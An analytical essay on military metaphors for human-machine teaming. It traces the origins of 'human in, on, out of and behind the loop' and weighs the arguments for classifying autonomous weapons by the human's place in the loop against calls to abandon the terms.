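# Military metaphors for human-machine teaming and their effect on doctrine about autonomy

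## What the loop is and what in, on, off and behind it mean

Human-machine teaming is a military term for people and autonomous or AI-enabled systems working on one task. Armed forces describe this teaming with metaphors, and the most common ones place a person relative to a loop. A human *in the loop* approves what the machine does, and a human *on the loop* watches it and can stop it. When the human is *out of the loop*, the machine runs without either check. Other metaphors compare the pair to a centaur or to a pilot with a loyal wingman, or describe the machine as a teammate or a plain tool.

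Officials, engineers, lawyers and campaigners all use these expressions but disagree about what they do. Some think the labels mark real differences between weapons, while others think the same label fits almost anything. They also disagree on whether the person near the machine controls the result, and on whether the wording shapes doctrine (a force's official guidance on how it fights) or only follows it. Any answer depends on what the loop is, and the word, which engineers used first, now refers to at least four different cycles.

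### The control loop

A control loop keeps a quantity at a desired value. A sensor measures the quantity, a controller compares the measurement with the target and calculates a correction, and an actuator carries it out. The arrangement is a loop because the correction changes what the sensor measures next. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, switches the heating on or off, and measures the temperature again.

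A human is in the loop in the literal sense when a person does part of the loop's work. A pilot who holds altitude by hand, for example, reads the altimeter, judges the error and moves the stick. The signal passes through the pilot, so if the pilot stops responding, nothing corrects the aircraft's height.

Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced the phrase "human in the loop" to American research on missile fire control. The earliest printed use they found is in a 1958 Naval Research Laboratory report, though they suspect that engineers were already saying it in the 1940s. Those engineers thought of the person as a component that was hard to model. Birmingham and Taylor observed in a 1954 paper that a human operator adapts to whatever system he is given and makes up for its faults. This helps the designer, but it also means that an equation describing the operator in one control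 loop fails in the next. They wanted the operator's task to be, where practicable, "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". They knew that people also monitored machines for safety, but they treated monitoring as a separate job. Anderson and Fort's reading is that "the human in the loop" meant the person acting as a component.

Pedelty (1965), in *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for NASA, used the phrase to divide control systems into closed loops without a human, which receive fairly constant commands, and systems "containing a human in the loop". Pedelty also described how engineers turn the second kind into the first. They get the system working with a person in it, establish what the person does to control it, and design machinery that does the same. They can remove the person if the machinery is precise and reliable enough; otherwise the person stays,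 with less to do. Pedelty's example of partial automation was the autopilot, which steadied roll, pitch and heading while the pilot still had to watch for other aircraft, severe weather and obstructions.

For Pedelty, the human in the loop was the part of the work that engineers had not yet managed to automate. This early usage did not concern moral judgement or accountability. People who now use the phrase to describe a safeguard treat human involvement as a benefit rather than a limit of automation.

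Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer who studied remotely operated machines, added a further arrangement, supervisory control. In direct teleoperation, the operator drives the distant machine by hand. In supervisory control, the machine closes its own loop between sensor and actuator, and the operator uses a second, outer loop to monitor, operate or reprogram it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, reproduce part of Sheridan's drawing and call it a real "human in the loop" system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, equates supervisory control with a human *on* the loop who can intervene and deactivate the machine. Both descriptions are defensible, because the operator is inside the outer loop, which Wilson and colleagues are describing, but outside the inner one, which the ICRC has in mind.

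### Three other loops

Officers are most likely to have met the OODA loop in training. John Boyd, a colonel in the United States Air Force, described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the side that gets through the cycle faster keeps its opponent off balance. The cycle belongs to a pilot or a whole command and involves no machine. Later writers used it to measure the autonomy of machines. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) explain that a machine is considered more autonomous the more of the four stages it can carry out without people, and that its independence can vary from stage to stage and from function to function. In their account, the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun detects targets by itself but does not move, navigate or fire without people, so someone can be in the OODA loop at the deciding stage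 but absent from it at the observing stage.

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. A common American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Different people in different places usually carry them out. The chain becomes a loop only when the assessment leads to another strike. Officials mix the two images. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli 2026), an article by a United States Army lawyer, quotes an Air Force account of an exercise with an "accelerated kill chain". The exercise's stated purpose was to see how a machine could support the human in "the decision loop". The officials also praised it for putting warfighters "in the loop early", but here "the loop" meant the development of the software, which programmers were still writing.

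The last sense comes from ordinary speech, where keeping colleagues in the loop means keeping them informed. Wilson and colleagues point out that someone kept in the loop this way is not normally expected to act. The person doesn't have to send anything back, so the return path that defines a control loop is missing. Wilson and colleagues think that people who talk about decision systems slip from one sense to the other, and carry the reassurance of a control loop over to an arrangement that only informs.

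The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a hypothetical drone strike that shows how much the four senses differ. A drone is about to lose the best conditions for attacking a vehicle, and its operators receive an alert and a request to authorise the strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating and has neither approved nor refused the request. With one second left, the drone attacks, and six noncombatants die.

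Suppose that an autopilot flies this drone. The operator then has no part in the control loop that keeps it in the air, and at most supervises that loop. In the OODA loop of the attack, the drone observes and orients, and the operator is supposed to decide, but when time runs short the drone does that too. The kill chain includes many more people. The operator acts late in it, after the campaign planner who authorised the weapon for this operation and before whoever assesses the damage. In the everyday sense, the operator was in the loop throughout, because they received and read the alert.

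A spokesman could therefore truthfully say that there was a human in the loop, even though a critic would be right that the drone fired without one.

### The definitions of 2012

In the debate on weapons, the usual reference for the three labels is *Losing Humanity*, a report that the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch published in November 2012. It set off what Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop*, a legal article on the same subject, called a lively and important debate over the lawfulness of such weapons. Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by the part a person plays in their use, and DiNapoli quotes its three definitions:

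- A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command".
- A human-on-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override what it does.
- A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction".

The loop is the cycle of selecting a target and attacking it. In all three definitions the robot may select the target, and they differ in the person's role after that. Under Human Rights Watch's definition, a human in the loop need not have found the target, compared it with others or known of it before the machine presented it. The Patriot air-defence missile, as described in The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*, fits this definition well. Programmers set its targeting criteria and the system can select targets by itself, but it will not fire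 until someone presses a button marked "Confirm". Directive 3000.09, the American defence department's policy of the same year, makes similar distinctions under other names.

The third definition is the weakest. Taken literally, it may describe nothing, because people design, build, program and position every weapon. Anderson and Fort report this objection from a 2020 article by Hammes. The definition becomes usable if it covers weapons that select and attack targets with no human input or supervision *after activation*. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), an engineering paper from outside the weapons debate, applies all three terms to the control of aircraft and spacecraft. It makes the same allowance, since its out-of-the-loop machine may still receive some initial guidance from an operator.

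That paper also matches each arrangement to the pace of the work and the available communication, without ranking the three by merit. Human approval of every action suits infrequent decisions, such as planning a trajectory. Supervision suits work that moves too fast for a person to approve each step, and leaving the human out suits places where regular communication is impossible.

Of the three labels, *on the loop* is the youngest. The earliest use Anderson and Fort found is in a 2000 paper about devices that let people feel virtual museum objects, where "on" seems to have referred to hands-on contact with a surface, not to supervision. By 2011 a paper on planning drone missions was using the term for a person who monitors an automated process, and a year later another paper used it for a person who actively guides one. The meaning is still not fully settled. Cowen and Williams (2021), in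 *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, give the human on the loop control only over the planning of the machine's autonomy, and reserve the power to start or stop it for the human in the loop. Most writers would also give the human on the loop the power to stop the machine.

### Off the loop and behind it

*Out of the loop* is nearly as old as *in the loop*. According to Anderson and Fort, Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo programme, called "man out of the loop" a catch phrase in 1963. A writer in 1988 described the expression as military jargon for removing people from a control system entirely. DiNapoli gives *off the loop* as an alternative to *out of the loop*, and The Strategist lists "in the loop, on the loop or off the loop" as the positions under debate. The philosopher Nathan Wood gives the most exact definition in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*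 (2026). Following what he says is military parlance, he applies "off-the-loop" to systems that a human cannot guide or override after deployment. These uses show no difference in meaning between *off* and *out of*, so the two are best read as synonyms.

Wood's phrase "once deployed" matters because people who disagree about such weapons are often considering different periods of time. In The Cipher Brief's *Former Top NATO Commander Warns of Drone Swarm Threat*, the interviewer describes drones that choose and attack their own targets after launch, and concludes that they have no operator in the loop. General Philip Breedlove, who holds that no weapon is truly autonomous, replies that a human chose the target area. They agree about what the drones do, but the interviewer considers only what happens after launch, while Breedlove includes the human's earlier decision.

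*Behind the loop* has no settled meaning, in military use or outside it. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a British training card on military AI produced with the defence ministry's science laboratory, lists in, on, over, beside, out of and after the loop as positions for the human, but not behind. The phrase does occur in data science, where the full title of Meng (2023), *Data Science and Engineering With Human in the Loop*, also includes behind and above as separate positions. In an online forum thread, *What does human-in-the-loop really mean in practice?*, a contributor suggests that where trust in a system is high, the human can move on, above "or even 'behind'" the loop. This is thin evidence for a definition, but it does show that the word suggested distance to someone who used it unprompted.

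The phrase could describe either of two better-developed ideas, though the sources for both use other words. The first is about people who act before the machine runs. *Humans Outside the Loop* (2023) describes how people exert control over a system by selecting data, making design decisions, and training, testing and tuning it. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the American National Defense University, describe human authority moving "upstream" into design, programming and authorisation as systems grow more autonomous. The second idea is about people who act after the machine has finished. On the British card, the human *after* the loop reviews the operation and gives feedback.

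| Source | Word used | Where the human is |
|---|---|---|
| Meng | behind | A place in data science and engineering, separate from "in" and "above" |
| Forum contributor | behind | Further from the system, when trust in it is high |
| *Humans Outside the Loop* | outside | In data selection, design, training and testing |
| Annett and Giordano | upstream | In design, programming and authorisation, before the action |
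| British training card | after | In review and feedback, once the operation is over |

English allows both of the developed readings of "human behind the loop". The phrase can describe someone who stands behind a decision, having prepared or backed it, or someone who falls behind it and arrives too late. For a weapon these are opposite roles, because the first person set the limits within which it killed someone, while the second only finds out afterwards that it did. The phrase is therefore uninformative until the speaker says which meaning is intended.

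### What the prepositions carry with them

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), George Lakoff and Mark Johnson gave the standard account of how such expressions work. They argued that a metaphor lets people understand one kind of thing in terms of another, but only selectively. English speakers talk about arguments as wars when they say that they attack positions, defend claims and shoot down objections. This emphasises the contest in an argument and hides the cooperation, such as the time that two opponents give each other. A frame is also selective, since it consists of the features that a description emphasises, whether or not the description is a metaphor. For example, "strike authorised by an operator" and "strike recommended by software" can frame the same event differently.

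The loop metaphor comes from engineering and suggests a closed, repeating circuit with definite places on it. It omits most of what an engineer would want to know about a person in one of those places, such as how long they have to act, what they can see and whether their signal arrives in time. The prepositions also suggest who starts an action, who can stop it and who is accountable for it.

A person *in* the loop is a necessary part of it. Nothing starts without him, so he can stop an attack by doing nothing, and it seems natural to hold him responsible for an attack that went ahead. When the person is *on* the loop, the attack proceeds unless he intervenes. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the causal roles that people play in AI systems, uses two further metaphors, calling him a "switch" and not a "gate", able to redirect a process that runs without him. The operator in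 the Modern War Institute's story was therefore on the loop of selecting and attacking, even if the request for authorisation implied that he was in it, because the drone fired when no answer came. An operator in that position is responsible for failing to intervene, which is a different fault from ordering the strike.

The word *on* can also make the human sound like a superior, although the change from *in* to *on* has taken away his part in each decision. Lakoff and Johnson noticed that English puts control above and subjection below: people have control *over* others and are *on top of* a situation. Whether listeners hear *on the loop* this way is an empirical question that the linguistic pattern cannot settle. It is easier to show that the metaphor leaves out time. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* argues that the speed of many automatic systems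 will often make a suitable intervention impossible, and that network delays make matters worse when the supervisor is far away. A supervisor who cannot intervene in time is still described as on the loop.

*Off* and *out of* the loop suggest that nobody starts the action, nobody can stop it, and so perhaps nobody is responsible. Wood disputes the last step with the example of an office thermostat. Suppose he can set it only early in the morning, and it then adjusts the room to suit him all day. When a colleague with a medical condition visits, the thermostat cools the room because Wood is wearing a thick sweater, and the colleague suffers. Wood could not intervene then, but he still holds that the thermostat was under his control and that he is at fault because he forgot the visitor when he chose the setting. He argues that people who deploy an off-the-loop weapon can likewise control it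 through the limits they set beforehand on its targets and use.

The argument shows that a person can be responsible for an action that happens in their absence. How widely it applies depends on how well the person who sets the limits can foresee what will happen within them. Wood knew his office and could have remembered his guest. A commander who sends a weapon into a contested area for some hours knows much less about who will walk into it, so far more depends on the preset limits.

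Under the upstream reading of *behind*, too many people could be held responsible, whereas *off* seems to leave no one responsible. Annett and Giordano expect that as human influence shifts to design and authorisation, authority will spread across designers, commanders and operators, and that it will become harder to say whose decision a given strike was.

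## The case for classifying weapons by the human's place in the loop

The best argument for loop terms is that they reduce a technical description of a weapon to the question of what it does if its operator does nothing. The loop here is the cycle of selecting a target and attacking it, as in Human Rights Watch's definitions. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless the human stops it. With the human out of the loop, it attacks and nobody is in a position to stop it. A commander can put this question to an engineer, and so can a legislator who has to decide whether to permit a weapon but cannot trace how far each designer, commander and operator will influence a future strike.

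### What happens if the operator does nothing

Suppose a missile battery defends an airfield, and its software classifies an object on radar as an incoming missile. In one version, the interceptor launches only if the operator presses a button. In another, it launches after ten seconds unless the operator presses a button to stop it. A third version has no operator and launches automatically. If the operator freezes or has left the console, or a shell has cut the console's cable, the first version does not fire, so it lets a real missile through but does not shoot down an airliner mistaken for one. The other two versions shoot down the object in either case.

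All three versions use the same radar, software and interceptor. They differ in what the weapon does by default, which determines the consequences of a human lapse, so people can choose between them by asking which mistake would be worse. A ship's crew under missile attack has good reason to accept a weapon that fires unless someone stops it. The same default is harder to defend for a drone that searches for individual people, because a delay usually does less harm there and a mistake kills the wrong person.

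Marra and McNeil (2012), in *Understanding “The Loop”*, a paper on regulating drones, argued that the difference between approval in advance and a veto is "more than semantic". They relied on legal scholarship about default rules, which apply when nobody chooses otherwise. That scholarship suggests that the choice of default may affect the outcome, but it isn't about weapons, so it is only indirect evidence of how an operator with a few seconds to decide will behave. If the operator doesn't respond, however, the design determines the result, because a weapon that needs approval won't attack, while one subject only to a veto will.

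A broken radio link has the same effect as an operator who does not respond. Marra and McNeil (2013) reported that the links between drones and their remote pilots regularly cut out and left the aircraft circling in automatic holding patterns. An armed drone that needs approval to fire will not fire if it loses its link. If the human is on the loop, a lost link puts the human out of the loop, unless the designers have programmed the drone to hold fire when contact fails. A legislator who understands the default test will therefore also know to ask what a weapon does when it loses contact.

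The answer is also fairly easy to check. An inspector doesn't need to understand the software to take the weapon to a test range, tell the operator not to touch the controls, and see whether the weapon fires.

The question of what happens if the human does nothing has a clear answer even when the machine supervises the human, an arrangement that none of the usual loop labels describes. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes a system that monitors the F-16 fighter while the pilot flies it. If the pilot is about to hit the ground and does nothing, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits until after a human pilot would have reacted, so that it does not interfere with the mission. The paper credits the system with saving 13 pilots since 2014.

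### Grading automation in more than three steps

Engineers had finer distinctions than these three long before the debate on autonomous weapons. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles remotely and set out ten levels of automation as options for a designer. The original table filled three pages, and later writers have usually reproduced a shorter version. The table below follows the one in Marra and McNeil, with the nearest loop label added.

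| Level | What the computer does | Nearest loop label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the human does everything | In |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | In |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | In |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | On |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | On or out |
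| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | On or out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Out, in most cases |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Out |

Up to Level 5, nothing happens without the human, but from Level 6 the computer acts even if the human does nothing. Marra and McNeil describe Levels 6 to 9 as leaving the human varying degrees of approval or veto, but only Level 6 includes a veto before the action. At Level 7, the human finds out afterwards. Finding out afterwards may still be useful if the action continues, because an operator who learns that a gun has fired one burst can stop the next, but it is no use if the weapon has launched a single missile that nobody can recall.

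The scale also distinguishes between systems that share the label "human in the loop." At Level 2 the operator sees every option, while at Level 5 the operator sees only one and approves or rejects it.

Rating each machine with one number is still too crude, because a machine can do a great deal of one kind of work and very little of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, they separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function has its own grade, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the four functions correspond roughly to the four steps of the OODA loop. They also warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing them,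 and that it can give the operator the new task of coordinating with the machine.

A flight-simulator experiment shows how this grading works for a weapon. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots carried out a targeting task with three levels of computer help while doing separate tracking and monitoring tasks by hand. The targeting task's grades on the four functions are as follows:

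| Function | Manual | Partly automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information: locating the target | Pilot | Computer | Computer |
| Analysing it: identifying the target | Pilot | Computer | Computer |
| Deciding: whether to release the weapon | Pilot | Pilot | Computer |
| Acting: releasing the weapon | Pilot | Pilot | Computer |

The pilot is in the loop in the first two conditions under the default test, because the weapon stays on the aircraft if the pilot does nothing. But the pilot finds and identifies the target in the manual condition, and relies on the computer for both in the partly automated one. The label therefore depends only on the last two rows. A supporter of loop terms can accept this, because those are the rows in which someone authorises the use of force, and can ask for the other grades when it matters how much the pilot knew.

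The pilots made significantly more tracking errors in the manual condition than in either automated one, and the two automated conditions also differed from each other. Automating part of the targeting therefore affected a task that the pilots still did entirely by hand. Twelve pilots are a small sample, but an earlier experiment also suggests that the human's place in a system affects how the system performs. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several levels of automation on a control task and found that operators recovered less well from an automation failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them.

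Military researchers adopted the same approach. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan listed choosing an appropriate level of automation among ten problems in supervising forces that share information over a network. The US Air Force's research laboratory produced its own scale, with eleven levels and a separate description for each step of the OODA loop. Marra and McNeil explain that a machine could be at Level 10 for observing because it is aware of every object around it, but at Level 5 for deciding because it can avoid collisions but depends on people for larger objectives.

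Firlej and Taeihagh divide weapons by a different set of functions: movement, navigation, targeting and triggering. They point out that a precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, and sometimes navigates by itself, but a person chooses its target. It is highly automated, with a human in the loop for target selection.

### Asking which loop, which steps and how much discretion

Marra and McNeil considered the language of the debate "too imprecise" to bring out the relevant differences between drones and older machines. They kept the concept of the loop, but their main complaint was that people apply "in the loop" or "out of the loop" to a whole machine, when a machine goes through the OODA loop dozens or even thousands of times in one mission. A drone may complete one loop to hold its course, another to avoid an aircraft and another to fire a missile. A person might approve only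 the last of these, so neither phrase describes the whole mission.

They would fix this by asking which of the four steps in a particular loop the machine performs, and how autonomously it performs them. Its autonomy depends on how often it needs an operator, how well it copes with surroundings its programmers did not foresee, and how free it is to change its plan. They illustrate this with an imaginary robot, Hal, which has to travel a mile down a road and meets a boulder halfway.

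Hal might need a person to steer it past the boulder, might stop and ask permission to go round, or might go round unless a person objects. These versions differ in how much they need the operator. Hal might also have no sensors and fail to notice the boulder, or have sensors good enough to deal with an obstacle nobody anticipated. Now suppose Hal normally attempts only moves with at least a 90 per cent chance of success, and its only way forward is a jump with an 80 per cent chance. A cautious Hal stops and calls for help, while a more assertive one lowers its threshold and jumps. Similarly, a weapon's software might become less strict about identifying a target when it could not otherwise complete its mission. A legislator would want to know about this behaviour even if a human had to approve the shot.

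Marra and McNeil turn these distinctions into possible rules. The law could let a drone complete any loop that ends in movement through empty space, but forbid it to operate above Level 5 on Sheridan's scale when the loop ends in a shot, even if it was technically capable of more. This would in effect write the default test into law, since the drone could not fire without approval. Other rules could cover the earlier steps. For example, if a first scan suggested that children were nearby, the drone might have to watch for longer or use more of its sensors before continuing.

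The right rule depends on its purpose. Lawmakers who care most about accuracy could require long observation, a high level of confidence and perhaps a human veto. If accountability matters most to them, they could require a person to approve each use of force. But Marra and McNeil add that they could instead let the machine decide and hold the commander responsible for its errors, so keeping a person in the loop is only one way to make someone answerable.

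The classification also has to apply to each mode of operation, because one weapon can have several. Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships, has four. In semi-automatic mode, a human decides when to shoot and at what, but in "casualty" mode, the system can shoot without prior approval to save the ship. Whether Aegis has a human in the loop therefore depends on its mode.

### Time and information as part of the definition

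The default test is not enough on its own, because a weapon that gave its operator half a second to approve an attack would still count as having a human in the loop, as long as it did not fire without approval. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, from the US Air Force's research laboratory, adds further conditions to its definitions. For a human to be in the loop, nothing may happen without approval, and the actions must also be slow enough for both the human and the machine to know the state of the system. The human must also have time to evaluate the machine's recommended action.

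Under the paper's definition, a human is on the loop only if they receive updates from the machine and on the state of whatever it controls, and give guidance while it acts. The paper sets no such conditions for a human out of the loop.

These definitions are much more demanding than those of Human Rights Watch. However, the paper does not state how many seconds are enough, and its description of a human on the loop does not mention the power to halt the machine. A legislator would have to add both before using the definitions in a rule for weapons.

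### What has to be true for the labels to work

The position depends on two assumptions. The first is that people can agree on the boundary of the loop, so that two people looking at the same weapon will classify it the same way. Two examples from the American Security Project, a think tank, show why this takes some care. Its example of a human in the loop is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analyses drone imagery and passes its findings to human decision-makers. Its example of a human on the loop is Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire by itself while a human may intervene. The loop is a targeting process involving many people in the first example and the firing cycle of one gun in the second.

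A supporter can answer that users of the terms only have to state where the loop starts and ends, for instance from when the machine presents a target to when the weapon fires. DiNapoli wants the American defence department to abandon the terms, but concedes that they may be useful for isolated and well-defined decision cycles. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many military systems have such cycles.

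The second assumption is that a person's place in the loop tracks their control over the result. The default test guarantees part of this, because an operator who withholds approval prevents the attack as long as the weapon works as designed. It doesn't guarantee that an operator who approves has exercised any judgement. Marra and McNeil acknowledge this problem in their account of the USS *Vincennes*, whose Aegis system shot down a civilian airliner in 1988 that had been mistaken for an Iranian fighter. They say the crew had a veto but let the system shoot, and they treat this as a case of operators trusting a machine over their own judgement. If operators approve nearly everything a machine proposes, a weapon that needs approval will attack almost the same targets as one that only allows a veto, and the two will differ mainly when nobody responds.

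## The case for giving up loop terms

A legislator who knows that a weapon has a human in the loop still knows little about who controls it if operators approve nearly everything the machine proposes. Some military writers have concluded that the armed forces should stop using the phrase "human in the loop." DiNapoli argues for this at length and raises four objections. People can draw the boundary of the loop wherever they like. The phrase sets no minimum standard for what the human does. It draws attention to the operator and away from the people who designed and tested the system. It also defines the human's position relative to the machine, but he thinks war is a human activity in which machines should be subordinate.

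DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to replace loop terms with a requirement for meaningful human control, by which he means that a person can understand and shape what a system does. His objections to loop terms don't depend on this proposal, and some are much stronger than others.

### Where the loop begins and ends

The boundary problem is older than the current generation of AI. In *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary?*, a 2024 article in the magazine Providence, Joseph Chapa illustrates it with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. Chapa is a US Air Force pilot with a doctorate in philosophy. According to Air University Press' *Lt Col Joseph O. Chapa*, he was the first Chief Responsible AI Ethics Officer of the Department of the Air Force.

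A fighter pilot who wants to fire an AMRAAM first picks up an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile, and releases the missile. The missile flies to a predetermined volume of air, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates the best course for hitting it. The human can be described as in or out of the loop for the same missile, depending on whether the loop includes the pilot's decision to target the aircraft and release the weapon or only the missile's choice of course.

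Both descriptions are true, but they refer to different loops. The wider loop is the relevant one for identifying who chose to attack this aircraft, and that was the pilot. The default test gives the same result, because the missile stays on the wing if the pilot does nothing. The AMRAAM is therefore a problem only for people who don't say which loop they mean. The case would be harder if a second aircraft had entered the same area by the time the missile arrived, because the missile might home in on the one the pilot hadn't chosen.

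DiNapoli's own examples are harder to classify. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for controlling its speed and following distance. The Air Force's planned "loyal wingman" is an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed fighter. Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, compared the fighter pilot to someone calling plays in American football. DiNapoli finds it tempting to say that the play-caller is on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would say that a human who gives only the initial order is out of it. The answer may change again if the wingman interrupts its mission to deal with a threat to the pilot.

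Chapa made the same point in another 2024 article, *Please Stop Saying "Human In-The-Loop"*. DiNapoli reports that Chapa reworked General Norman Schwarzkopf's "mother of all briefings" with an imaginary swarm of autonomous drones, and argued that the humans could be described as in, on or out of the loop.

The obvious remedy is to say which loop is meant each time, but a narrowly defined loop can leave out people whose work can get someone killed. The International Committee of the Red Cross specifies the loop by limiting its definition of autonomous weapons to the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. This makes the wingman easier to classify, because one can ask who selects each target, regardless of who called the play. But *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study of automated decisions, points out that the narrow definition leaves out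 people who build, train or use software that recommends targets.

Three systems that the US military tested in 2020 show how much can fall outside the loop. TITAN, a ground station, compiled data from various sources. Prometheus used the data to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched the targets with weapons. If an officer then approved a strike, a human would be in the loop for the attack, although software had found and located the target and proposed how to destroy it. DiNapoli notes that none of the three counts as a weapon system, so Directive 3000.09 does not cover them. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar gap in European data protection law, which restricts "solely automated" decisions with significant effects but can fail to cover the automated steps before a human's final decision.

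Naming the loop also leaves "in" and "on" undefined. Cowen and Williams do not give the human *on* the loop the power to stop the machine. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision as *in* the loop, including supervisors whom others would place on it. A careful speaker therefore has to define both the loop and the preposition, and after that no longer needs the word "loop". This is a good argument against using the phrase as shorthand, but a weaker one against using it as a defined term in a regulation, since any replacement would need a definition too.

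Levels of autonomy have a similar defect. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department stop debating how to define these levels, because one system can be at several of them at the same time. The board preferred to look at how people and machines should divide the work at each stage of a mission. Its advice counts against giving a whole drone one grade, but counts less against grading each loop separately, as Marra and McNeil do, or each function, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens do.

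### Whether there is a loop at all

Wilson and colleagues object that many of the systems in question have no loop. Decision systems take information from many sources, and nobody routinely expects the outcome to flow back to each source, so these systems lack the return path of a control loop.

They allow two exceptions. One is the control of robots, where engineers designed the return path from the beginning. The other is interactive machine learning, in which people's feedback improves the system's later classifications. The second is a real loop, but it is meant to train the machine and doesn't oversee its decisions.

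The first exception covers much military equipment, including any drone that a remote operator steers. Software that recommends targets looks more like the decision systems that Wilson and colleagues have in mind. But armed forces try to find out what their strikes have done. The last of the six steps in the American joint targeting cycle is an assessment, which can inform the choice of the next target. A system for screening job applicants may lack this kind of feedback.

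That path may not correct mistakes. In the first part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano warn that the data systems that informed a decision may also filter the evidence of its effects. Suppose software wrongly identifies a house as a command post because of the radio traffic around it. After the strike the traffic stops, and the same software records that the command post has been destroyed, so the feedback appears to confirm the original error. Annett and Giordano call this a decision loop that has become "self-referential", though they give no actual case of it.

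### What the person in the loop has to do

DiNapoli's second objection is that the phrase covers both an operator who understands the situation and one who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on, and would even cover one who is asleep at the switch. He supports this with Crootof and colleagues' list of nine roles that lawmakers may want a human in the loop to play. The first two columns below follow their list, and the third shows whether someone who approved everything could still play the role.

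| Role | What the person is there to do | Possible while approving everything? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and situations the system handles badly | No |
| Resilience | Act as a backup, or stop the system in an emergency | No |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | Hardly |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | Open to dispute |
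| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Yes |
| Stand-in | Show that something has been done, or represent human values | Yes, for the first |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Yes, a little |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | Yes |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Often |

DiNapoli concludes that a term covering both the corrector and the warm body is of little use for governing weapons. Crootof and colleagues, who drew up the list of roles, keep the term but want lawmakers to say which role the person has and to regulate the whole system so that the person can perform it. They add that roles may conflict. For example, an operator whose job is to slow decisions down is badly placed to defend a ship against a missile that arrives in seconds.

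Others have tried to repair the vocabulary. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) keeps the usual three positions and describes a fourth, human-in-command, for people who determine what the AI does at a high level. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, calls for a careful taxonomy of the ways people can control AI-enabled weapons. Some legal definitions count a human's involvement only if it is "meaningful". Crootof and colleagues left this condition out of their definition because they were studying existing law, which regularly puts people into automated processes without making sure they can do their job.

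A good definition can therefore answer the second objection, but only for people who have read it. When a spokesman says on television that there is a human in the loop, viewers hear the phrase without the conditions in the definition.

The story of Stanislav Petrov suggests what a person needs to supervise a machine effectively. In 1983 Petrov was on duty with the Soviet Air Defence Forces when his equipment warned of an imminent nuclear attack, and he correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen tell the story in the Carnegie Council's list of seven myths about being on the loop. They stress that Petrov had thirty minutes, understood the limits of the machine's analysis, and had the power to override it. They doubt that a supervisor today would have these advantages.

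Two of their seven points concern the speed of automatic systems and the delays of remote supervision. The others are that:

- nobody can understand and oversee all the sensors, data and software that make up a system;
- few people can examine code while it is running, and fewer still have the necessary security clearance;
- people who supervise a largely autonomous machine get bored and stop paying attention;
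- the humans in question come from a narrow group that may not represent those affected;
- automation erodes the skills that people would need to question it.

Leins and Kaspersen argue these points briefly and cite hardly any research for them. The first two also go too far, because a person can often stop a machine without understanding all of it. A pilot can switch off an autopilot without reading its code. The points about boredom and lost skills are harder to answer, because a more reliable machine may make both problems worse. They also count against DiNapoli's replacement, since a bored supervisor with fading skills does not have meaningful control either. Leins and Kaspersen would first ask whether automation suits the task at all.

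### Humanwashing

A phrase with no minimum standard is easy to use. Sellers and commentators can mention a human to present a system in the best light, without disclosing its possible drawbacks, which Wilson and colleagues call "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Dooling, in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, makes a related complaint about American administrative law, that the vocabulary of AI helps lawyers keep up with the technology but people sometimes use it to mislead.

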